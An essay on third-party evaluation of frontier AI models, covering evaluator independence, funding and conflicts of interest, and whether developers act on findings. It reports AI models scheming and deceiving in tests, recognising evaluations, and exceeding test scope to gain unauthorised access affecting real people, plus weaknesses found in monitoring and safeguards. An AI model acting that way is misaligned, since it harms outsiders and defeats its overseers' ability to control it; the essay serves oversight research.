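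The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows why a developer should not have the final say in assessing its own model. In OpenAI's test of whether a model would go beyond its permitted targets, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI cited this result in its launch announcement as evidence that customers could trust Astra. However, Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects in AISI's exercise, which OpenAI reported in the system card but not in the announcement. The two results can both be correct because the situations were different.

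No single test can cover every situation in which a model might misbehave, so it makes sense to have at least two outside groups with different ideas about what to try. Apollo Research and AISI both tested Astra. Neither needs classified knowledge or has a product to sell if the result is good.

Even an excellent outside evaluator may not be able to trust its results, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs of this recognition. A second model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the recognition seems connected to something the tested model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached 6 or more in 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, and criticises Anthropic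 for giving almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The audit was too reassuring if the model behaved better whenever it noticed a test, but the effect may be harmless if the model only became more talkative.

This is also the best argument for leaving the assessment to the developer. Finding the 43% figure required access to the model's internals, and the developer also has the training records and the logs of everyday use. An outside lead who could only send prompts would have none of these, and would be weaker than the developer's own team.

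The developer should give third-party evaluators better access. Apollo's list of claims about scheming would be a reasonable starting point if Apollo could examine all of the relevant training. The developer's engineers could also run their internal tools on transcripts that the evaluators choose. Until then, the evaluators should lead the assessments using the access they have and state what they could not rule out. The case against the developer leading is much stronger than the case that anyone can currently give a reliable assessment.

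### Large-scale manipulation

Someone could use a model to change many people's beliefs through personal conversations, or to run a network of fake accounts. Companies disagree about how seriously to take this risk. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, and Anthropic has a threshold for it, but OpenAI does not include it among its three tracked categories.

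Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 by having it run an influence campaign as an agent. The score fell within the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic reasonably called the result inconclusive. The test appears to be saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for it to distinguish between them. The model was also trying to influence simulated people, and a language model playing a voter may give in to an argument that would annoy a real voter.

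Experiments with real people are better, and outsiders can run them. AISI has long studied how AI can manipulate people's beliefs. In a study published in 2025, researchers from AISI and several universities had about 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training and the choice of prompt affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size did, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Those models are now old, but the study shows that outsiders can do this work at scale. They mainly need money, participants, and approval from an ethics committee.

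Independent researchers with public funding should lead persuasion assessments. The developer is a poor choice because persuasive, agreeable models can be good for business, as the trouble with GPT-4o's flattery suggested. Governments are not ideal either, because they try to persuade voters themselves and the opposition might reasonably doubt a ministry's judgement about which political messages are dangerous. A public institute such as AISI can fund and join the research, as long as the methods and data are open enough for critics to check.

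A conversation in an experiment is very different from a real campaign, whose success depends on whether anyone sees the messages, how often, and from whom. Developers know which accounts they have banned for running such campaigns, and social media companies know how far the posts spread. Without those records, a researcher could show that a model is persuasive and still have little idea whether it has changed an election. So the researchers should choose the questions, and both kinds of company should have to share what they know. Even then, the right arrangement is less clear here than in the other areas.

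### What developers should keep doing

Developers would still do the daily testing. Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself, on several versions of a model during training as well as on the final one. METR published assessments of four new Claude models between June and November 2026, but it could not have done the same for every checkpoint.

Developers can also try ideas that are not ready for an official test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's model predicts which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. OpenAI also had an outside group, Sequitur Research, test how much of a simulated laboratory procedure with harmless organisms the model could carry out. An experiment like this may become the next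 standard test, and it would be better not to wait for a committee to approve it.

Third parties should check how developers decide which models need thorough testing, because that decision is the weak point. Anthropic may skip slow and expensive methods such as uplift trials if it thinks a model does not advance the state of the art. This saves effort, but a weak quick test could then prevent a stronger one from being run. Third parties should rerun a sample of the quick tests, especially those with reassuring results, and once or twice a year they should thoroughly test a randomly chosen model that the developer considers ordinary. If the thorough test finds something the quick ones missed, the developer needs better quick tests and should recheck its other low scores.

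The table lists who should lead the assessments in each area, with separate entries for known and new biological and chemical weapons. "Confidence" refers to the choice of lead, not to how dangerous the models are.

| Area | Lead | Supporting role | Required access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Specialist evaluators such as SecureBio | Developer screens early versions, government reviews sensitive questions | Versions with and without safeguards, before and after launch | High for biology, medium for chemistry |
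| New biological and chemical weapons | Government institute with a panel of outside specialists | Specialist evaluators build tests, developer blocks risky uses until the result is in | Helpful-only version, fine-tuning, and enough time for trials with people | Medium |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Government weapons experts | Developer provides the model and builds filters, a second cleared laboratory repeats the test | Helpful-only version on a secure government system | High for nuclear, medium for radiological |
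| Cyberattack | Government testing institute, separate from agencies that carry out attacks | Private firms run standard tests and repeat the main ones, developer keeps attacking its own model | Version without cyber safeguards, good tools and a large computing budget | Medium |
| Autonomous action and automated AI research | Specialist evaluators inside the company, such as METR | Developer collects data, a second evaluator or government checks redacted evidence | Internal models, monitoring systems, project records and staff | Medium |
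| Scheming | At least two specialist evaluators, such as Apollo and AISI | Developer runs its internal tools on cases the evaluators choose | Raw reasoning, checkpoints, training data, activations and usage logs | High that the developer should not lead, low that current tests can settle the question |
| Large-scale manipulation | Independent researchers with public funding | Developers and social media companies share records of real campaigns | Helpful-only version and data on misuse | Low |

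## How independent are the evaluators?

An outside evaluation achieves little if the evaluators can't reach and publish conclusions the developer dislikes. Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer, or from whoever supplies the computing and other infrastructure. Refusing a developer's money is therefore not enough to make evaluators independent. They may also need the developer's permission to test and its consent to publish, they may have friends at the company or hope to work there, and the developer usually chooses them.

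### How honest people get a skewed result

Some evaluators charge for their work. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market rate. It refuses pay that depends on the result, accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. These rules are sensible, but they can't stop an evaluator from wanting another contract. An evaluator who wants one might spend an extra day checking an alarming result but accept a reassuring one straight away. They would then catch some false alarms but miss mistakes in the reassuring results.

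An evaluator that charges nothing still depends on the developer for access to unreleased models. If it has ideas for twenty tests but time for only five, it may leave out a test that annoyed the developer last time, and it could sincerely defend the five it chose.

When a company can block publication, the published reviews can mislead readers even if each one is accurate. If an evaluator writes five favourable reviews and five critical ones, and the company blocks three of the critical ones, the public sees five favourable reviews and only two critical ones. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's risk report for METR in October 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers know this only because METR told them. For an earlier review, METR published both the original and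 the updated version, with an appendix on the differences.

Personal ties are common in a field this small. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR responded that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Shared views may matter as much as personal ties. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) cites a warning that evaluators and company staff often have the same social networks and similar views about which risks matter. If so, they may overlook the same problems.

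The developer's choice of evaluator can distort a result more than any of these. Suppose five honest evaluators each estimate how dangerous a model is. The true value is 50, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10. An evaluator picked at random is right on average. But the lowest of five draws from a standard normal distribution averages about −1.16, so the lowest of the five estimates averages:

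50 − 1.16 × 10 ≈ 38

A developer that could compare all five estimates and publish only the lowest would make its model look much safer than it is, even though no evaluator had said anything false. A developer that knew from experience which evaluators tend to be lenient could get part of the same benefit.

Kalkar and colleagues point to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. AI developers have the same freedom today. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. This is close to true for unreleased models, but anyone can test a released model without the developer's invitation.

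### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve organisations, which Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* dates the Forum's standard, AEF-1, to 4 December 2025. Its full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, and it includes a checklist for each evaluation. The main conditions are:

- Evaluators can at least send the model prompts of their own choosing, and ideally can examine its internals.
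- They have enough time, and enough computing power to repeat tests and explore.
- They control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.
- The developer has no organisational or financial control over them.
- They disclose potential conflicts of interest, and nobody takes part who holds shares in the company or has an immediate family member who does.
- They are open about their methods.

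SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has adopted it and publishes some of its pre-release reports independently of the developers.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the standard's checklist covers only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It doesn't cover a job they left last month or hope to start next month. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

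Some of Bak-Coleman's examples involve evaluators that the leading developers use. One member of the METR team that assessed AI research at Anthropic in October 2026 was discussing a job with Anthropic, but METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI employee contributed to METR's report on OpenAI and three other companies, but the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, received an investment from OpenAI's rival Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not forbid the arrangement.

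These cases don't show that anyone's findings were wrong, and Bak-Coleman found the job talks through METR's own published disclosures. But two more questions, about recent work and job offers, would easily close the gaps. The fear of losing future access, which Bak-Coleman also raises, would be much harder to address. Even if an evaluator discloses that fear, only the developer can remove it, for example by guaranteeing access for several years whatever the findings.

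The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, set stricter terms for evaluators who work inside companies. It says frontier developers should not own or govern them, pay them according to their findings, or have other significant commercial business with them. The last condition would probably exclude Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, because the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to large organisations. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, but Accenture could still lose a valuable partner by publishing a damning report, even if its work was careful.

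### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to fix such problems comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. The state required certain polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

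They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to the new system, which changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant no longer paid them.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. These were the back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

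The researchers also had engineers measure pollution at plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The difference also appeared among auditors who worked under both systems at once, so the new system hadn't simply attracted more honest people. The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest threat from the regulator.

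This is strong evidence that the terms of an audit can change what auditors report and what companies do. It can't show which change mattered most, because the plants in the new system got all of the changes at once. So a developer that paid its evaluators through a pool but still chose them could not expect the same results.

The comparison with AI has other limits. Unlike the plants, AI developers can usually refuse an audit. The regulator could also punish a plant that polluted too much, so plants had a reason to clean up once the reports became accurate. An accurate report about an AI model may not lead to any penalty for its developer.

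Back-checks would also be harder. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two good teams can get very different results from the same model because one has better tools or a cleverer idea, as OpenAI's and Irregular's attempts to hack with Astra showed. A disagreement would therefore be weak evidence of dishonesty. Paying evaluators to agree with a back-check could even discourage them from looking for dangers that other people miss.

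There are also far fewer AI evaluations to check. Suppose a regulator rechecks each report with a probability of 20%. If an auditor files 15 false reports, the chance that the regulator rechecks at least one is 1 − 0.8^15 ≈ 96%. If an evaluator files four, the chance is only 1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 59%. But with so few reports, a second team can repeat the most important parts of all of them.

### A fund between developers and evaluators

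In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed something similar for AI. They want to build on independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets specific requirements. Several US states have begun to write such bodies into law, but Kalkar and colleagues think legislators have paid too little attention to who will pay and choose the IVOs.

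Under their proposal, an oversight body would decide which organisations qualify as evaluators. A separate fund administrator would collect compulsory fees from the companies, then select and pay an evaluator for each job. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the administrator. The table compares this with the Gujarat experiment.

| Dependence | Gujarat experiment | Kalkar and colleagues' proposal |
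|---|---|---|
| Money | Fixed fee from a central pool | Compulsory company fees, which the fund administrator pays out |
| Permission to test | Audits already compulsory | An arbitration authority makes binding decisions on access |
| Consent to publish | Reports went to the regulator | The oversight body gets the full report and the public gets a structured statement |
| Personal and career ties | Random assignment, with back-checks on the results | Staff with shares step aside, and evaluators sell no advice to companies they evaluate |
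| Choice of evaluator | Random | The fund administrator chooses |

The proposal also includes a protected reserve to pay for repeat tests and incident investigations. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work, so it could serve as a check on the original evaluation. Allowing "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding is another good feature. At present, if a company withholds a document, the report may not mention the subject at all. Under the proposal, the report would have to state what the evaluator could not assess and why.

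Kalkar and colleagues draw on American accounting, where listed companies pay compulsory fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. Each company still hires and pays the firm that audits it, so the proposal for AI goes further than this precedent. Kalkar and colleagues also cite the fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 to fund reviews of their products by the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency charges the industry but still makes the decisions itself. However, Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after the agency has negotiated the terms with drug companies, so compulsory fees don't completely end an industry's influence over its reviewers.

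A voluntary fund would be quicker to set up. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier companies to pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would gather the founding members and provide the first capital. Because the Forum is the companies' industry association, the fund would do less to separate evaluators from developers. A company that disliked a report could also stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta first put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board needs further payments from Meta to keep operating.

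The compulsory version needs an oversight body, a fund administrator, an arbitration authority, and bodies to set standards and certify evaluators, which is a lot of administration for a handful of frontier developers. Kalkar and colleagues partly avoid this objection by including companies that only use AI, for example to screen job applicants, but the few qualified evaluators would then have more companies to evaluate. A single administrator that favoured one school of thought could also do more damage than one biased evaluator, because it would choose all of them. Assigning qualified evaluators at random would reduce this danger, at least in fields with several to choose from.

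### The case against METR

METR has examined more frontier developers from the inside than almost any other private group, so critics have scrutinized its independence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators such as METR with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no and gives four reasons.

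The most serious concern about METR's independence is its social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with similar relationships would have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR's funding less independent than it looks. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't cut off its supervisor's access.

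Donations fund METR. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, or at their direction. But it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning free use of their models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges replies that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, and that the ones METR gets could be worth millions of dollars.

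Anthropic can reasonably give METR free tokens for evaluations, because an evaluator can't test a model without running it, and it would be odd for METR to pay Anthropic for the chance to inspect its models. But free use of the models for other research is a benefit METR would miss. METR could pay for that use itself, or at least publish its value.

Gyges also notes that METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a US research institute, which in turn got money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR but admits having no proof. METR's own list of supporters shows a more direct link. It includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor,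 Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds similar connections among many of the Forum's members. An investor who gives to an evaluator may want tough evaluations, but METR could make such links easier to judge by listing its major donors' stakes in AI companies.

The best reply to Gyges is that METR has publicly criticised both Anthropic's monitoring and its argument that the risk from automated research is very low. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please its friends would be unlikely to have done either. This isn't conclusive, because METR has also agreed that the risk from Anthropic's recent models was low. The real test would come if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop using a valuable model.

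METR's staff are also more modest about their role than Amodei was. METR had said that nobody should consider its early work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit. Writing in a personal capacity nine days after Gyges's essay appeared, METR's Ajeya Cotra worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

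Gyges is therefore right that METR can't do what a bank supervisor does. It can't demand documents or impose penalties, and better rules on conflicts of interest wouldn't change that. But the essay doesn't show that METR's findings are unreliable. Without METR, the public would know less about Anthropic, and no regulator is ready to replace it. METR could adopt one of Gyges's proposals right away by having an accounting firm publicly review its conflicts of interest.

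### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to explain what they are seeing. When OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, it cited an investigation into their handling of sensitive information and called their conduct a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press. It denied that safety concerns were the reason.

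All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak, who had been METR's contact at the company, reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company has declared off limits, and a company can enforce a genuine rule only against people who cause trouble. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the messages, the rule as it stood at the time, and how the company treated other employees who did something similar.

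The dispute also shows a gap in most proposals for independence, which address pressure on evaluators but not on their sources. A developer could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before an assessment starts, on what its staff may tell the evaluators. If it later suspected an employee of sharing more than the agreement allowed, someone outside the company's management could review the case before any dismissal.

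### Too few evaluators, in too few countries

Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff, which makes strict rules harder to apply. No institution yet certifies AI evaluators, and there are no agreed criteria for doing so. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators on sample cases, as forensic laboratories do with their analysts. Where possible, the samples would be hidden among real work so that evaluators don't know which cases are tests.

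Independence can conflict with skill. Someone who trained models at OpenAI last year knows where to look for problems, but also has old colleagues there and may own shares in the company. If evaluators barred everyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years, they would lose some of their best people. Bak-Coleman describes a better rule, which American heart specialists use when writing medical guidelines. Experts with ties to an affected company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations concerned. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer could help design a test of OpenAI's model while people without such ties interpret the result.

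The shortage is worse outside a few rich countries. Adan and colleagues examined twelve projects that evaluated AI in African languages or settings, and organisations outside Africa led four of them. Some African teams designed their own tests but relied on computing, funding or model access that others could withdraw. Projects whose teams controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent. The paper cites a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power for their work.

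Government institutes show a similar pattern. In all three of the international network's published joint tests, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models. According to UK AISI, the network has now finished its first best-practice guidance, which should help new evaluators, but they will still need computing power and access to models. Most countries where people use these models still can't check developers' claims themselves and have to rely on evaluators from the countries where the developers are based.

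## Do developers act on what third parties find?

A developer may change nothing even when an evaluator has good access, reaches an independent conclusion and is right. Some companies have fixed a fault within a day of hearing about it. More often the public record shows no specific response, and outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed the problem quietly or ignored it.

### How often the public can see a response

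Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to count the responses in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Harvard research centre published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, which the researchers narrowed down as follows:

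1. They looked for adverse findings that rested on empirical evidence and concerned an identifiable model or developer. The problem also had to be a possible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. This left 211 findings.
2. They applied criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance, which 179 findings met.
3. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company. This meant a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to have documented it publicly and explicitly credited its source.

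They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86%.

Using the developers' own frameworks was sensible, because a company can't easily dismiss a danger that its own policy describes. But the definition of a response is demanding. Suppose an institute reports a way around a model's safeguards. It counts as a response if the company announces that it retrained a filter after the institute's report, and if retraining was proportionate to the risk. Retraining the filter without telling anyone doesn't count, and neither does replying that the company is always improving its safeguards, because that names no mitigation.

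### What the 86% can't prove

The figure therefore depends on what companies publish as well as on what they do. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have acted on 25 + 77 = 102 of the 179, or 57%. To reach 90%, they would have had to fix about 137 of the 154 without documenting it properly. That seems unlikely, since companies usually like to advertise their safety work, but the public record doesn't rule it out.

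Companies have some reasons not to disclose the weaknesses they fix. Describing a repaired weakness can help attackers find similar ones, and admitting to it can embarrass the company or help someone who is suing it. Only the risk from attackers is a good reason for secrecy, and it justifies leaving out technical details. The company can still announce that an institute reported a weakness and that the weakness has been fixed.

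The set of findings could also make developers look less responsive than they are. Developers had less than four months to respond to a finding from August 2026 before the study came out. Some problems are almost impossible to fix, such as those in a model that people have already downloaded. If an evaluator reports a fault privately before a launch and the developer fixes it, the evaluator may never publish it, so some of the best responses may be missing from the 449 reports.

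On the other hand, a documented response doesn't prove that an evaluator made a difference. The company's staff may have found the same fault already, or the new safeguard may not work. So the 86% is the share of serious findings for which the public can't see any specific action by the developer, not the share of dangers that developers ignored. That is still a problem when the findings concern severe risks.

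Governments did little to make up for this. The Belfer Center researchers found documentation that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about 19%, and only one case involved binding action. Again, some influence may not be visible, because legislators often respond to evidence that accumulates over several years, and the text of a law doesn't usually cite the evaluations that influenced it.

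### Warnings about models and safeguards

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, either internally or publicly. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card that May. Anthropic explained that the early version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that it had largely fixed this before the release.

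Anthropic's public response to Apollo's findings was about as clear as an evaluator can hope for. But Anthropic's own tests had found similar behaviour, so it might have fixed the problem without Apollo. The evidence that the problem was fixed also came from Anthropic, because Apollo's published results covered only the early version of the model. An Apollo test of the final version would have been much more convincing.

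Government institutes have prompted faster repairs. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some led to changes in the product or its filters. Anthropic also strengthened its safeguards after the two institutes found ways around them. Both companies publicly credited the institutes.

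These faults were probably easier to act on than most. Software companies have dealt with reports of security flaws for decades, the team responsible is usually obvious, and the evaluator can repeat the attack to see whether it still works. But a retest doesn't always happen. AISI, for example, could not properly test GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards.

In October 2026, METR found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The best evidence that OpenAI had fixed them would be METR attacking the same monitors again and failing.

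### When the fault is in the argument

It is harder to say what counts as a repair when an evaluator criticises a company's reasoning, as METR did with Anthropic's February 2026 argument about Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The survey was also small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR objected more broadly that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research before being able to automate all of it.

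METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, because it had better evidence than Anthropic had presented. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to cover the planned changes. The updated review still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A revised report probably wouldn't count as a response under the Belfer study's definition, because it doesn't change the model, its safeguards or who can use it.

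Revision is now a normal part of these reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts from Anthropic. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, the February original and a later version received on 3 March. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits to reach AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels. Clearer documents help outsiders judge a company's case and may expose a weak safeguard that somebody then repairs, but improving the argument without changing the safeguards doesn't make anyone safer.

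### An incident during the test itself

AISI discovered one problem because its own test caused harm. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

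AISI published its report on 4 August 2026. By the end of the month, Anthropic had published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which announced changes to its security and alignment work and also covered three other incidents. The company blamed poor operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in earlier system cards. AISI's test showed that they could affect people outside the simulation.

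The clearest evidence of repair is a change to the test: AISI no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber testing. This makes a similar accident less likely, but it doesn't reduce the model's tendency to do harm. To show that Anthropic has fixed that tendency, evaluators would have to give a later model similar temptations in a properly sealed simulation, preferably one that the model doesn't recognise as a test.

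An outside review can also have an effect before the reviewers find anything. Anthropic had found three cybersecurity incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to someone else's system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found no further cases of similar severity.

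Anthropic might have found the missing transcripts anyway, but having to show its records to someone else seems to have helped. A study that counts only responses to published findings would miss this effect.

### METR's verdict on the August risk report

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. One section concerned misalignment, the danger that its models might act against people's intentions in situations where the stakes are high. According to the outline of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the case for low risk rested on eight claims. Three of them help to explain METR's response:

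- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is very unlikely.
- If a model has a known fault, or one that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic can probably prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

In their October review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They criticised the company's monitoring and considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

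A customer who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss why they agreed, and that the reason may not hold for later models. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, a more capable successor may not be, whereas there is at least some hope that good training and strong safeguards will carry over. Anthropic's own list of limitations says that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

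Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and had no chance to attack the monitoring themselves, although another METR researcher had done so in March.

Anthropic's comments on METR's draft review led to minor changes in wording and methodology, but Anthropic did not use its right to veto the review. This is some evidence of good faith, though it would be stronger if the review had been more damaging, for instance if METR had concluded that Anthropic should stop using a model.

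Before the review came out, Anthropic had agreed on new terms with the METR team working in its offices. The company can't veto that team's publications, according to a statement quoted in Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian-language report on the agreement (2026). Anthropic can require redactions only in categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

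These terms address the limits on METR's access and its freedom to publish, but not its criticism of the monitoring. To address that criticism, Anthropic would need to improve the monitoring and let METR try to get past it.

### Does evaluation give false comfort?

Some critics think evaluations without consequences do more harm than good. A test protects people only if a bad result stops or changes something, and developers can mostly decide whether it does. Yet outside testing makes it look as though someone is overseeing developers. Gyges goes further, calling the suggestion that METR could be a meaningful check on Anthropic so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

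The critics also object that evaluations shift the burden of proof. If a technology might kill a great many people, they argue, the company should have to show that it is safe. At present, the company can carry on until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous, and the outsider often has just a few days of access, with the company's permission. Evaluators may also attract money and talented people who could otherwise campaign for binding rules. And when evaluators report that a model can't yet do something terrible, people may relax when they should be preparing for the next model.

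METR's October review supports opposite decisions depending on where the burden of proof lies. METR's best guess is that the risk is low, so Anthropic can continue if the rule is that it may do so unless somebody shows that the risk is high. But METR also found the evidence far from adequate to rule out dangerous misalignment with confidence, so Anthropic can't continue if it must rule that out first. Anthropic currently chooses which rule to follow.

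Defenders of evaluation reply that binding rules need working tests. A legislature can order companies to measure whether a model might escape human control, but the order achieves little if nobody knows how. Evaluators develop the methods and train the people that a regulator would need later. Some testing laws already exist, and more will take effect in 2027.

Evaluations can also help people who have no power over the developer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used AISI's results on Astra to urge organisations to prepare for attacks, which they could do without OpenAI's permission. Customers can choose a different model. Without weak evaluations, people might have to rely on the company's own claims rather than on strong laws.

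The critics are mostly right about reassuring results but mostly wrong about alarming ones, which give hospitals, journalists and legislators something to act on even if the developer does nothing. A reassuring result gives them no reason to act, so if it is wrong, its only effect is to make them less careful. It is much harder to establish whether evaluations draw effort away from campaigns for regulation, because the same findings that reassure one politician may persuade another that the problem is real.

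Evaluators can reduce the danger without stopping their evaluations. At the start of each report, they can state which decision depends on the result, who will make it and what they could not rule out. If no decision depends on the result, they should say that at the start too, because the company may later quote the more reassuring parts in a launch announcement.

### A procedure for responding to findings

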